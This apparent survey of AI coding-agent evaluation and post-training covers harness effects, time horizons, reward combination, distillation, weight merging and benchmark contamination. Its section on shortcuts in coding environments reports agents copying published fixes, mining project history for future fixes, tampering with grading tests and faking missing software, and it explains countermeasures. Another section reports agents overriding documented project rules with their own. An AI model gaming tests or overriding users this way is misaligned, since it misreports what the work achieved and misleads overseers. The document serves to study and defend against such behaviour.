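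The notes on SWE-Marathon, which sets very long coding tasks, matter more. K3 scored 42% and Claude Fable 5 scored 35%, but safety filters sent 35% of Fable 5's tasks to a fallback model, and Kimi had adapted the tasks that need a graphics processor to suit a different chip. K3's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better at coding. K3's score on Toolathlon-Verified was 73.2% in the launch post from Kimi (2026) and 76.5% in the later model card, and the notes on neither page explain the change.

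A harness can also hurt a model's performance by discarding information. K3's training kept all of its earlier reasoning in the context, and Kimi warns that quality may become highly unstable if a harness doesn't pass that reasoning back. A poor score in such a harness would be due to the missing reasoning rather than a lack of skill.

In a controlled comparison, Dan and colleagues gave three open models the same tasks and time limit in three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't limit how long each command can run.

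| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness barely affected the accuracy of the two stronger models, but it changed Inkling's by 7.5 points. It had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. The differences in accuracy were small partly because the test is easy, and a model that solves 97% of tasks has little room to improve.

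Older results show larger effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified from 52.8% to 63.7%, depending on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher in the harness built by its developer, xAI, than in a public one. But a developer's own harness does not always raise scores. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. With three runs per task, the difference is about nine of 159 runs, which could be chance.

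A time limit can lower a score by less than the number of timeouts suggests. Dan and colleagues gave each system 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, but in 65 of those its work already passed. More time could have fixed at most 13 failures, which would add two points to its score of 94.9%.

Running several agents at once also improves scores on some tests. R&D World reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together. The lower score is the relevant one for users who can afford to run only one agent.

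Internet access made the largest difference. In an early check of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost successes amount to almost 16 points on a 731-task benchmark, more than the gap between the best and worst systems on the repaired version.

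### Shortcuts in coding environments

Microsoft AI found three shortcuts when an AI monitor and human reviewers read its training rollouts. Agents copied published fixes, searched a project's stored history for the future fix, and tampered with the tests that would grade them. These shortcuts can arise without an intention to cheat, because training rewards passing tests and reading the answer is often the easiest way to pass.

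Developers respond by removing opportunities to cheat. Microsoft AI allows only the internet connections that a task needs, if any. It deletes every trace of changes made after the task's starting point but keeps the earlier history, because programmers legitimately consult it. It hides the new tests until grading and restores any test files that the agent has changed. The company acknowledges that agents can still interfere with the testing software despite these steps, so it continues to monitor transcripts.

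Where the grader runs can also change the result. Microsoft AI's grader runs the tests in the same container (a packaged copy of the project and its software) that the agent used, so the agent's changes to software outside the project can carry over into grading. Dan and colleagues instead extract the agent's changes to the project, apply them in a fresh container, and run the tests there. With the internet blocked, a few agents had faked a missing software component outside the project's files. All of these attempts passed in the agent's container and failed in the fresh one. Because an agent could still put a fake component among the project's files, the team also inspects the changes.

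Such cases occurred in only a handful of the 642 tasks, so they barely affect a benchmark score. They would do more damage in training, because RL would make them more common.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

A percentage score stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

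METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and checks the runs for reward hacking. Finally, it fits a curve for the chance of success, which has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then only one hour, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

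The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, like freelancers, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time. At a 50% horizon, an agent's success rate can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k on these tasks would level off near one third as k grew.

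By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

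The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

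Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. A constant doubling time can hide changes in how fast the models are improving.

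### Work without an automatic check

METR's standard tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check. Its November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of task, because it is easiest to apply where a program can check the result.

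The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete, real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a best score of 2.5%. About a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

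The same model scores near 90% on some other agentic tests but still fails to match the professional on most projects. A client can reject a design because one part looks wrong, whereas a program with clumsy code can still pass a hidden test. The index is therefore more useful for judging whether an agent can replace a contractor than for explaining why the agent fails.

Different ways of judging office work can also rank models differently. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric's criteria and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, 1800 against 1785. A 15-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 52%, so the safest conclusion is that meeting more criteria did not make Fable 5.2's work preferable overall.

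### Literal instructions and the user's aim

Designers of most coding benchmarks try to state everything the tests require, and much of the repair work on SWE-bench Pro involved adding missing details to the instructions, but real users often leave details out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer about half of the useful details that users added later.

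In one example from Liu and colleagues, the owner of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that adds the retry exactly as requested will charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues call the ability to find and meet such unstated requirements outcome alignment.

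The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, records or behavior. One version of the instruction states all five requirements. The partial version covers at most two, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. After a failed submission, a simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent may try again, up to four submissions in total. The table shows the share of tasks on which four of the models met all five requirements.

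| Model | Full instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

Success fell by 53 to 67 points across the eight stronger models tested when the instruction was partial. This measure exaggerates the problem, because missing one requirement counts the same as missing all five. The share of individual requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points, with Kimi K3 dropping from 92.2% to 68.8%. These losses are still serious, and they occurred even though the prompt told the models to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project. When the prompt told K3 to follow the instruction literally, it met only 34.7% of the requirements.

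Most of the failures were not programming failures. Liu and colleagues read 100 unsuccessful attempts. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent never fixed a problem that appeared in the output of a test run. Feedback helped with the problems the user had noticed, but after the first submission the stronger models fixed at most 17.6% of the remaining unreported problems. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tried, partly because the models stopped investigating too early.

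Research tasks caused more trouble than software tasks. An agent that misses a software requirement often gets an error when it runs the code, but a missing control in an experiment produces no error, so the agent has to notice it by reading the records.

The study leaves out Claude and Gemini models and tests agents with simulated users instead of real ones. Its score counts only the requirements met, so it doesn't penalize unwanted extra changes unless they break a requirement. Such changes are common enough that Kimi lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. The team attributes the problem to training on long, difficult tasks, and says that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous. It advises users who want to prevent this to write explicit limits into the system prompt, which means they must again state every requirement in advance.

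## Training several capabilities into one model

Improving one capability can damage another, because all of a model's capabilities share the same parameters. In MathIF, for example, training on mathematics alone made a model worse at obeying constraints. Developers catch such damage with regression tests, which recheck every capability after each change, not only the one the change was meant to improve. Conflicts can also arise within a single response, when one reward scores it high and another scores it low.

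### Several rewards on one response

Suppose a user asks for exactly three sentences and the model makes three attempts. A program scores each attempt 1 if it has exactly three sentences and 0 if it doesn't, and a reward model rates its quality from 1 to 5. The last three columns show ways to combine the two scores.

| Answer | Obeys | Quality | Sum | Strict priority | Gate plus quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
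| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.43 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer adds the scores, GRPO gives C an advantage of +1.22 and A one of −1.22, so the model learns to write well and ignore the limit. Giving more weight to obeying the limit would fix the problem in this group, but a good weight is hard to choose because the rewards have different scales and their spread varies between prompts.

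Microsoft AI avoids choosing one by using the priority order described earlier for instruction following, in which quality matters only if the whole group ties on obedience. A, B and C do not all tie, so A and B each get +0.71 and C gets −1.41. With up to 128 rollouts per prompt, complete ties may be rare, and quality would then seldom influence training on these prompts.

Wang and colleagues used the rule in the last column to train Nemotron-Cascade models that always reason. A response scores 0 if it breaks a constraint, and otherwise 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its quality relative to the group. This ranks C last and B above A. They adopted the rule after a reward for constraints alone had made responses worse by human standards, because even a poor summary got full marks if it was under 300 words.

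Microsoft AI's safety gate works in a similar way, giving any response that breaks the policy the minimum reward. The company did not average the quality and safety scores because, in the audit mentioned earlier, 87.8% of policy-breaking responses still scored 3 or more out of 5 for quality. If quality counted for 70% of the reward and safety for 30%, an unsafe response with a quality score of 0.9 would receive 0.63, while a safe but clumsy one with a quality score of 0.2 would receive only 0.44; with the gate, the safe response receives the higher reward.

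A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a helpful answer to a borderline question, that answer gets the lowest possible reward, which encourages the model to refuse. A developer who adds a safety gate therefore needs a regression test for over-refusal.

### Four ways to combine capabilities

Careful rewards do not remove conflicts between whole domains, such as mathematics and conversation. Developers handle these in four main ways.

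| Method | How it works | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential RL | One model trains on each domain in turn | Nemotron-Cascade | The developer's scores after every stage |
| Mixed RL | One model trains on all domains together, and each prompt keeps its own reward | DeepSeek-V3.2, V4's predecessor | Controlled comparisons on small models |
| Distillation | One student model learns from several specialists | DeepSeek-V4, MAI-Thinking-1 | Controlled comparisons on small models; only the developers' accounts for these two |
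| Weight merging | Arithmetic combines the specialists' parameters | K2-Horizon | Controlled comparisons on small models; the developer's scores before and after merging |

### Training in sequence

Wang and colleagues reran nearly the same set of tests after every training stage, so their report is an unusually complete record of whether capabilities got worse from one stage to the next. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons. Bold figures mark the capability each stage targeted.

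| After | ArenaHard (preference) | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RL on human preference | **89.9** | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| RL on instructions | 86.3 | **83.3** | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| RL on mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | **80.2** | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| RL on programming contests | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | **71.0** | 33.3 |
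| RL on software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | **38.5** |

Preference training lowered the IFEval score by nearly 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled IFEval's and a reward model that favored qualities that conflicted with strict constraints. The same stage raised the contest programming score by 10.6 points, although it used no programming prompts, apparently because the model had become less verbose and repetitive. The next stage raised the IFEval score above its level before preference training.

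They argue that a model forgets less under RL than under SFT. In RL the model trains on its own responses, so old behaviour keeps appearing and is reinforced if it still earns reward, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of new examples. They concede that the model can still forget when two domains have similar prompts and conflicting rewards, which fits the IFEval drop well.

Small losses can add up unnoticed when each stage is compared only with the one before. The ArenaHard score fell by 3.6 points and then by another 2.3, and after two partial recoveries it was still 4.1 points below its peak. A developer should therefore also compare each stage with the best earlier score. These regression tests also miss any losses in tool calling, because they don't measure it. On BFCL v3, a tool-calling benchmark, the two main Nemotron-Cascade models finished about three to four points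 below Alibaba's Qwen3 models built on the same base models. Without scores for each stage, it is unclear whether RL weakened this skill or SFT never fully taught it.

The best training order depends on the model and the rewards. When Wang and colleagues put instruction training before preference training in a model with switchable reasoning, the results were much worse. Yet Nvidia's next report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), puts instruction training first because the newer preference stage barely affected instruction following. Nvidia also combined multiple-choice science, tool calling and structured output in one stage and saw no declines. It kept long-context training separate because adding other domains to it lowered scores on unrelated tests.

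Scores drifted as the number of stages grew, even when the stages were carefully ordered. Nvidia therefore added a distillation stage to recover lost skills, using earlier versions of the same model as teachers. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a sequential pipeline that ends with the same remedy.

### Distilling specialists into one student

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on responses generated by the specialists. Microsoft AI combined its three specialists this way. For the reasoning and agentic specialists, it used responses from several points in training, with more from the later points. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, it used AI judges and simple rules to score the responses for correctness, style, structure and known defects. The company adjusted the mixture of responses based on test results.

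| Capability | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic skill | 11% | 9% |
| General helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The average reasoning example is roughly 25 times as long as the average helpfulness example. The company found that it should balance the share of examples rather than the share of tokens, and that the dominance of reasoning tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. Its account of this stage gives no specialist scores to compare with the combined model's, so outsiders cannot work out how much of each specialist's gain the combined model kept.

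SFT shows the student only text that the specialists wrote. In use, the student continues from its own text, including mistakes that a specialist would never have made. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the response and the specialist assess each token. DeepSeek used this method for V4, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

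Here θ stands for the student's parameters, and π_θ for the probabilities the student assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities from specialist i at the same point are π_{E_i}, N is the number of specialists (more than ten), and w_i is the weight given to each. The last part, the reverse KL divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E_i}(v)}$$

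where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the next token in a calculation must be "+" or "−". The student gives each 50%, and the mathematics specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero if the student adopts the specialist's probabilities. The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability rather than the teacher's. The student therefore pays heavily for favoring tokens that the specialist considers unlikely, but little for ignoring one of the specialist's less common alternatives. If it always chose "+", the divergence would be only 0.11.

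DeepSeek says the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem, although the formula sums over all the specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller version of this setup with two teachers, chosen by task type: one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness and safety.

Many developers save computation by scoring only the token the student wrote. In the example, "+" would score log(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and "−" would score −1.61. These average to −0.51, so the estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot between tokens. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of all the possible tokens at each step, of which there are more than 100,000. Nvidia used the single-token estimate in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and kept training stable by starting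 with a low learning rate and excluding tokens whose probabilities differed too much between its training and text-generation software.

Distillation gives feedback on every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for a whole response. In Nvidia's test, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference RL raised it to 80.7. Both methods scored about 71 on creative writing. The comparison overstates distillation's efficiency, because the 52 steps don't include the RL used to train the preference teacher.

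DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the capability losses often seen with weight merging and mixed RL, but it doesn't compare distillation with either method or report scores for the specialists. V4's results therefore show that distillation can produce a strong model, but not that it preserves more capability than the alternatives would.

### Merging weights

If the specialists all start from the same model, a developer can combine them without further training. The developer subtracts the starting model's parameters from each specialist's parameters to get that specialist's update, also called a task vector, and then adds some combination of the updates to the starting model.

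To merge the five specialists for K2-Horizon, the Institute of Foundation Models averages the change to most parameters over only the specialists that changed that parameter. If the search specialist alone raised a parameter by 0.010, the merged model keeps the full 0.010, whereas a plain average over all five specialists would reduce the increase to 0.002. If two specialists raised it by 0.010 and 0.006, the merged model's increase is 0.008.

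The parameters that process every token need different treatment, because all the specialists change them. The Institute splits each matrix of these parameters into directions and strengths (singular vectors and singular values), keeps the original strengths, and combines the changes in direction without counting shared changes more than once. To check that keeping the original strengths was reasonable, it rebuilt each specialist with them, which lost a median of only 1.4% of the specialist's update. The merge takes a few minutes.

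| Test | Before RL | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| HLE (scientific reasoning) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |

The merged model kept about 65% of the specialist's gain on τ³-Banking and 89% on HLE. It beat the specialist on the other three tests, so some of its improvement there must have come from specialists trained for other capabilities or from the merging itself.

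Search is the clearest case. The search specialist's average training score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average excludes attempts that ran out of context. If those count as failures, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. The specialist therefore had little improvement to pass on, yet the merged model gained nearly nine points on BrowseComp. The tool-use specialist's training score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%, and τ³-Banking was the only test on which merging lost a large part of the gain.

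These measurements come from a large model, but the Institute did not distill the same specialists or run mixed RL on their data. The table therefore does not show whether another method would have kept more.

### What controlled comparisons found

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to combine capabilities in small models. The first merges the weights of specialists trained in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. The second distills those specialists into one student, and the third runs mixed RL on data from the same domains. Each score below averages 32 attempts per problem by Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off. The last column averages all eight tests in the study.

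| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench | BFCL v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.6 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 39.9 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Weight merging | 43.3 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| Mixed RL | 47.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 41.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

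The methods' averages are within 1.4 points of each other, but their strengths differ. Mixed RL beat the mathematics specialist by 7.3 points on AIME 2026. On IFBench, distillation kept all of the specialist's gain, while mixed RL kept 71% and merging 66%. Distillation also kept the most on IFBench in a 4-billion-parameter model, with 91% of the gain, compared with 57% for merging and 51% for mixed RL.

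The specialists' updates help to explain this. Those for mathematics, science and coding point in similar directions, so they reinforce each other when added together. The instruction-following update is nearly unrelated to the others. Wu and colleagues multiplied every update by 0.6 before adding them, and the instruction-following update kept about 60% of its benefit because the others did not reinforce it. In mixed RL, progress in a domain that does not benefit from training on the others depends on its share of the prompts, which was 19% for instruction following. Distillation protects each domain separately, but its objective does not reward the student for surpassing its teachers.

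A student may be able to exceed that ceiling. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a variant that uses the teacher only to steer the student's own RL updates. The student beat the corresponding specialist on all four tasks, by an average of 14 points. But the method is designed for students learning from weaker teachers, which are easier to surpass.

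Which method takes the least compute depends on whether the specialists already exist. If they do, merging takes minutes, and distillation takes less than 0.2 times the compute used to train them. A developer without specialists could instead run mixed RL, which takes about 0.6 times the compute that training them would take. None of the three methods extended what the models could do with many attempts. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME, the resulting models were indistinguishable from the starting model. None of the methods reduced factual recall or long-context reasoning, though the training data included neither.

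Other comparisons of merging and mixed RL give a less settled picture:

- *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports similar benchmark results from the two methods and fewer GPU hours for mixed RL. But the mixed model's average score for process verification, which concerns the steps of reasoning rather than the final answer, collapsed to 58.1, far below that of the merged models.
- *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps. All the trained models scored between 12% and 16%, and two of the merging methods differed by a single task, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.
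- In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026), merging four agentic specialists caused a dramatic drop on three of the four tasks. Mixed RL improved two puzzle games and made a telecom customer-service task worse.

Merging worked in K2-Horizon, but it may therefore not work for another set of specialists. None of these studies used a model near the size of K2-Horizon or V4. Wu and colleagues did not test sequential RL, so the main evidence for sequential RL is its developers' stage-by-stage scores.

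### Which capabilities help each other

Transfer between capabilities is often one-way. Microsoft AI trained its agentic specialist on a mixture of agentic and reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks made training more stable and improved software engineering and tool calling, but the agentic tasks did not affect single-response reasoning. The company gives no figures for these results.

Wu and colleagues' measurements agree with this only in part. Training on mathematics raised the GPQA score by about five points, nearly as much as training on science did. But tool use was almost unrelated to the reasoning domains, and on the 4-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following made tool use worse. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Microsoft AI's agentic work includes repairing software, which draws on the same skills as contest programming, whereas Wu and colleagues trained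 their agent on simulated office tools. The Institute also found that coding RL on its small models worked better when the model had already been trained on mathematics, which suggests that reasoning skills build on each other.

A capability can also weaken because training no longer exercises it. Microsoft AI finished MAI-Thinking-1 with a short round of RL aimed at safety, over-refusal and style. Reasoning on complex tasks declined slowly during this stage unless the company kept some science, mathematics and coding problems in the mixture and allowed responses of up to 128K tokens. A regression test that used only easy problems, or was run only near the start of the stage, could have missed the decline.

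## Checking that a higher score means a better capability

A model's score can rise without the model becoming more capable. Li and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a higher score: the model can solve problems it could not solve before, it needs less computation to solve the same problems, or the measurement has changed. An evaluator should first check whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would explain, since this takes the least effort. Testing whether the skill carries over to new tasks should come last because it takes the most effort.

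### Noise

AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model scores 95%, and the 30 problems are a random sample of those the competition might have set, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{30}}\approx 0.04$$

or about 4 points. Microsoft AI points out that MAI-Thinking-1 exceeds Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025. The scores are 97.0% and 95.6%, a lead of less than half a problem.

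Repeating the test removes only part of this uncertainty. A model solves some problems only some of the time, so its score varies from run to run. The score also depends on which problems the test happens to contain. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem i, and testers run all n problems K times, the variance of the average score is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{K}\right)$$

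and more runs shrink only the second term.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds, which determine the tokens a model samples, and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that error to about 1.5 points, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems, which is about 6.7 points by the formula above.

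Two models that attempt the same problems share much of this second error, so an evaluator should compare them problem by problem. This comparison shows which model is better on these 30 problems, but the evaluator needs more problems to learn whether the lead would hold on others.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other teams had trained with RL, using ten seeds and one standard set-up. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on several mathematics tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, none significantly above the starting model's 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, still showed a gain, scoring 37.0%.

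### Equal conditions

A score difference larger than the noise can still come from the evaluation set-up. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings used for the published AIME scores of about 20 open models. Output limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, attempts per problem from 1 to 64, and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) from 0 to 0.7. In their own tests, changing the temperature alone moved scores by up to 15 points.

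The computer used for evaluation seemed to affect scores. One Open-RS model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Some of that difference was probably seed noise that averaging had not removed, because ten-run averages for such an erratic model would often spread over four or five points even on identical machines. Evaluation software can also change a score. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one program and 17.7% in another, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both.

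Prompts are a particular problem when training starts from a base model, which has never learned to use a chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with its official template than without it. RL with the template teaches the model to handle the format, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning only restores what the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one "spurious" prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

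The starting model should therefore be evaluated as carefully as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt, since those examples are easy to add.

The token budget and the number of attempts must also match. In the budget experiments described earlier, the same RL run looked like a large gain at 8K tokens and a large loss at 64K. Oh and colleagues found that post-training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Answer extraction matters too, because if a program accepts only one way of writing an answer, a model will score higher once it learns that form. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that recognizes equivalent expressions.

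Finally, evaluators need to record the versions of the test and its grader. The Institute of Foundation Models reports that it used version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, so readers can avoid comparing its scores with those from a later version. Its BrowseComp comparison is less controlled because K2-Horizon ran with a particular method of discarding old context, while the rival models' scores came from whatever harness each developer had chosen.

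### Contamination

Developers try to prevent contamination by comparing training documents with benchmark questions and removing matches. Microsoft AI applies three filters in turn to the problems for its reasoning specialist.

| Filter | How it compares two texts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes a short code from each question and looks for identical codes | The same question with one extra comma |
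| Near-duplicate | Measures what share of short character sequences the texts have in common | A paraphrase |
| Embedding | Turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the lists are | A translation or a disguised version that falls just below the cut-off |

The last two filters need a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more reworded test questions but also removes more legitimate problems that only share a topic with the test.

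The Institute of Foundation Models looked for eight-token sequences that its training data shared with benchmark questions, extended each match as far as possible, and removed documents with a high overlap score. Its main count was 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and about 85% of the matches were with the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Matching documents made up at most 0.026% of any dataset, but that rate is a poor measure of how much of a test had leaked. For example, the scan found 1,619 matches with MATH-500, which has only 500 questions. It found none with AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond. The Institute acknowledges that the method cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so a count of zero rules out only close copies.

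A filter also doesn't help the many researchers who start from a released base model whose pre-training data they cannot search. They have to test the model instead. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
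| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, many of which no one could solve from the visible part. On the newer LiveMathBench, it correctly answered 2%. Llama is an important control because some question endings are easy to guess. When shown 80% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 17.8% of the questions exactly.

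Comparing scores on old and new questions can also reveal contamination without access to the training data. The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues included both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each cell below gives the scores before and after RL.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
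| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |

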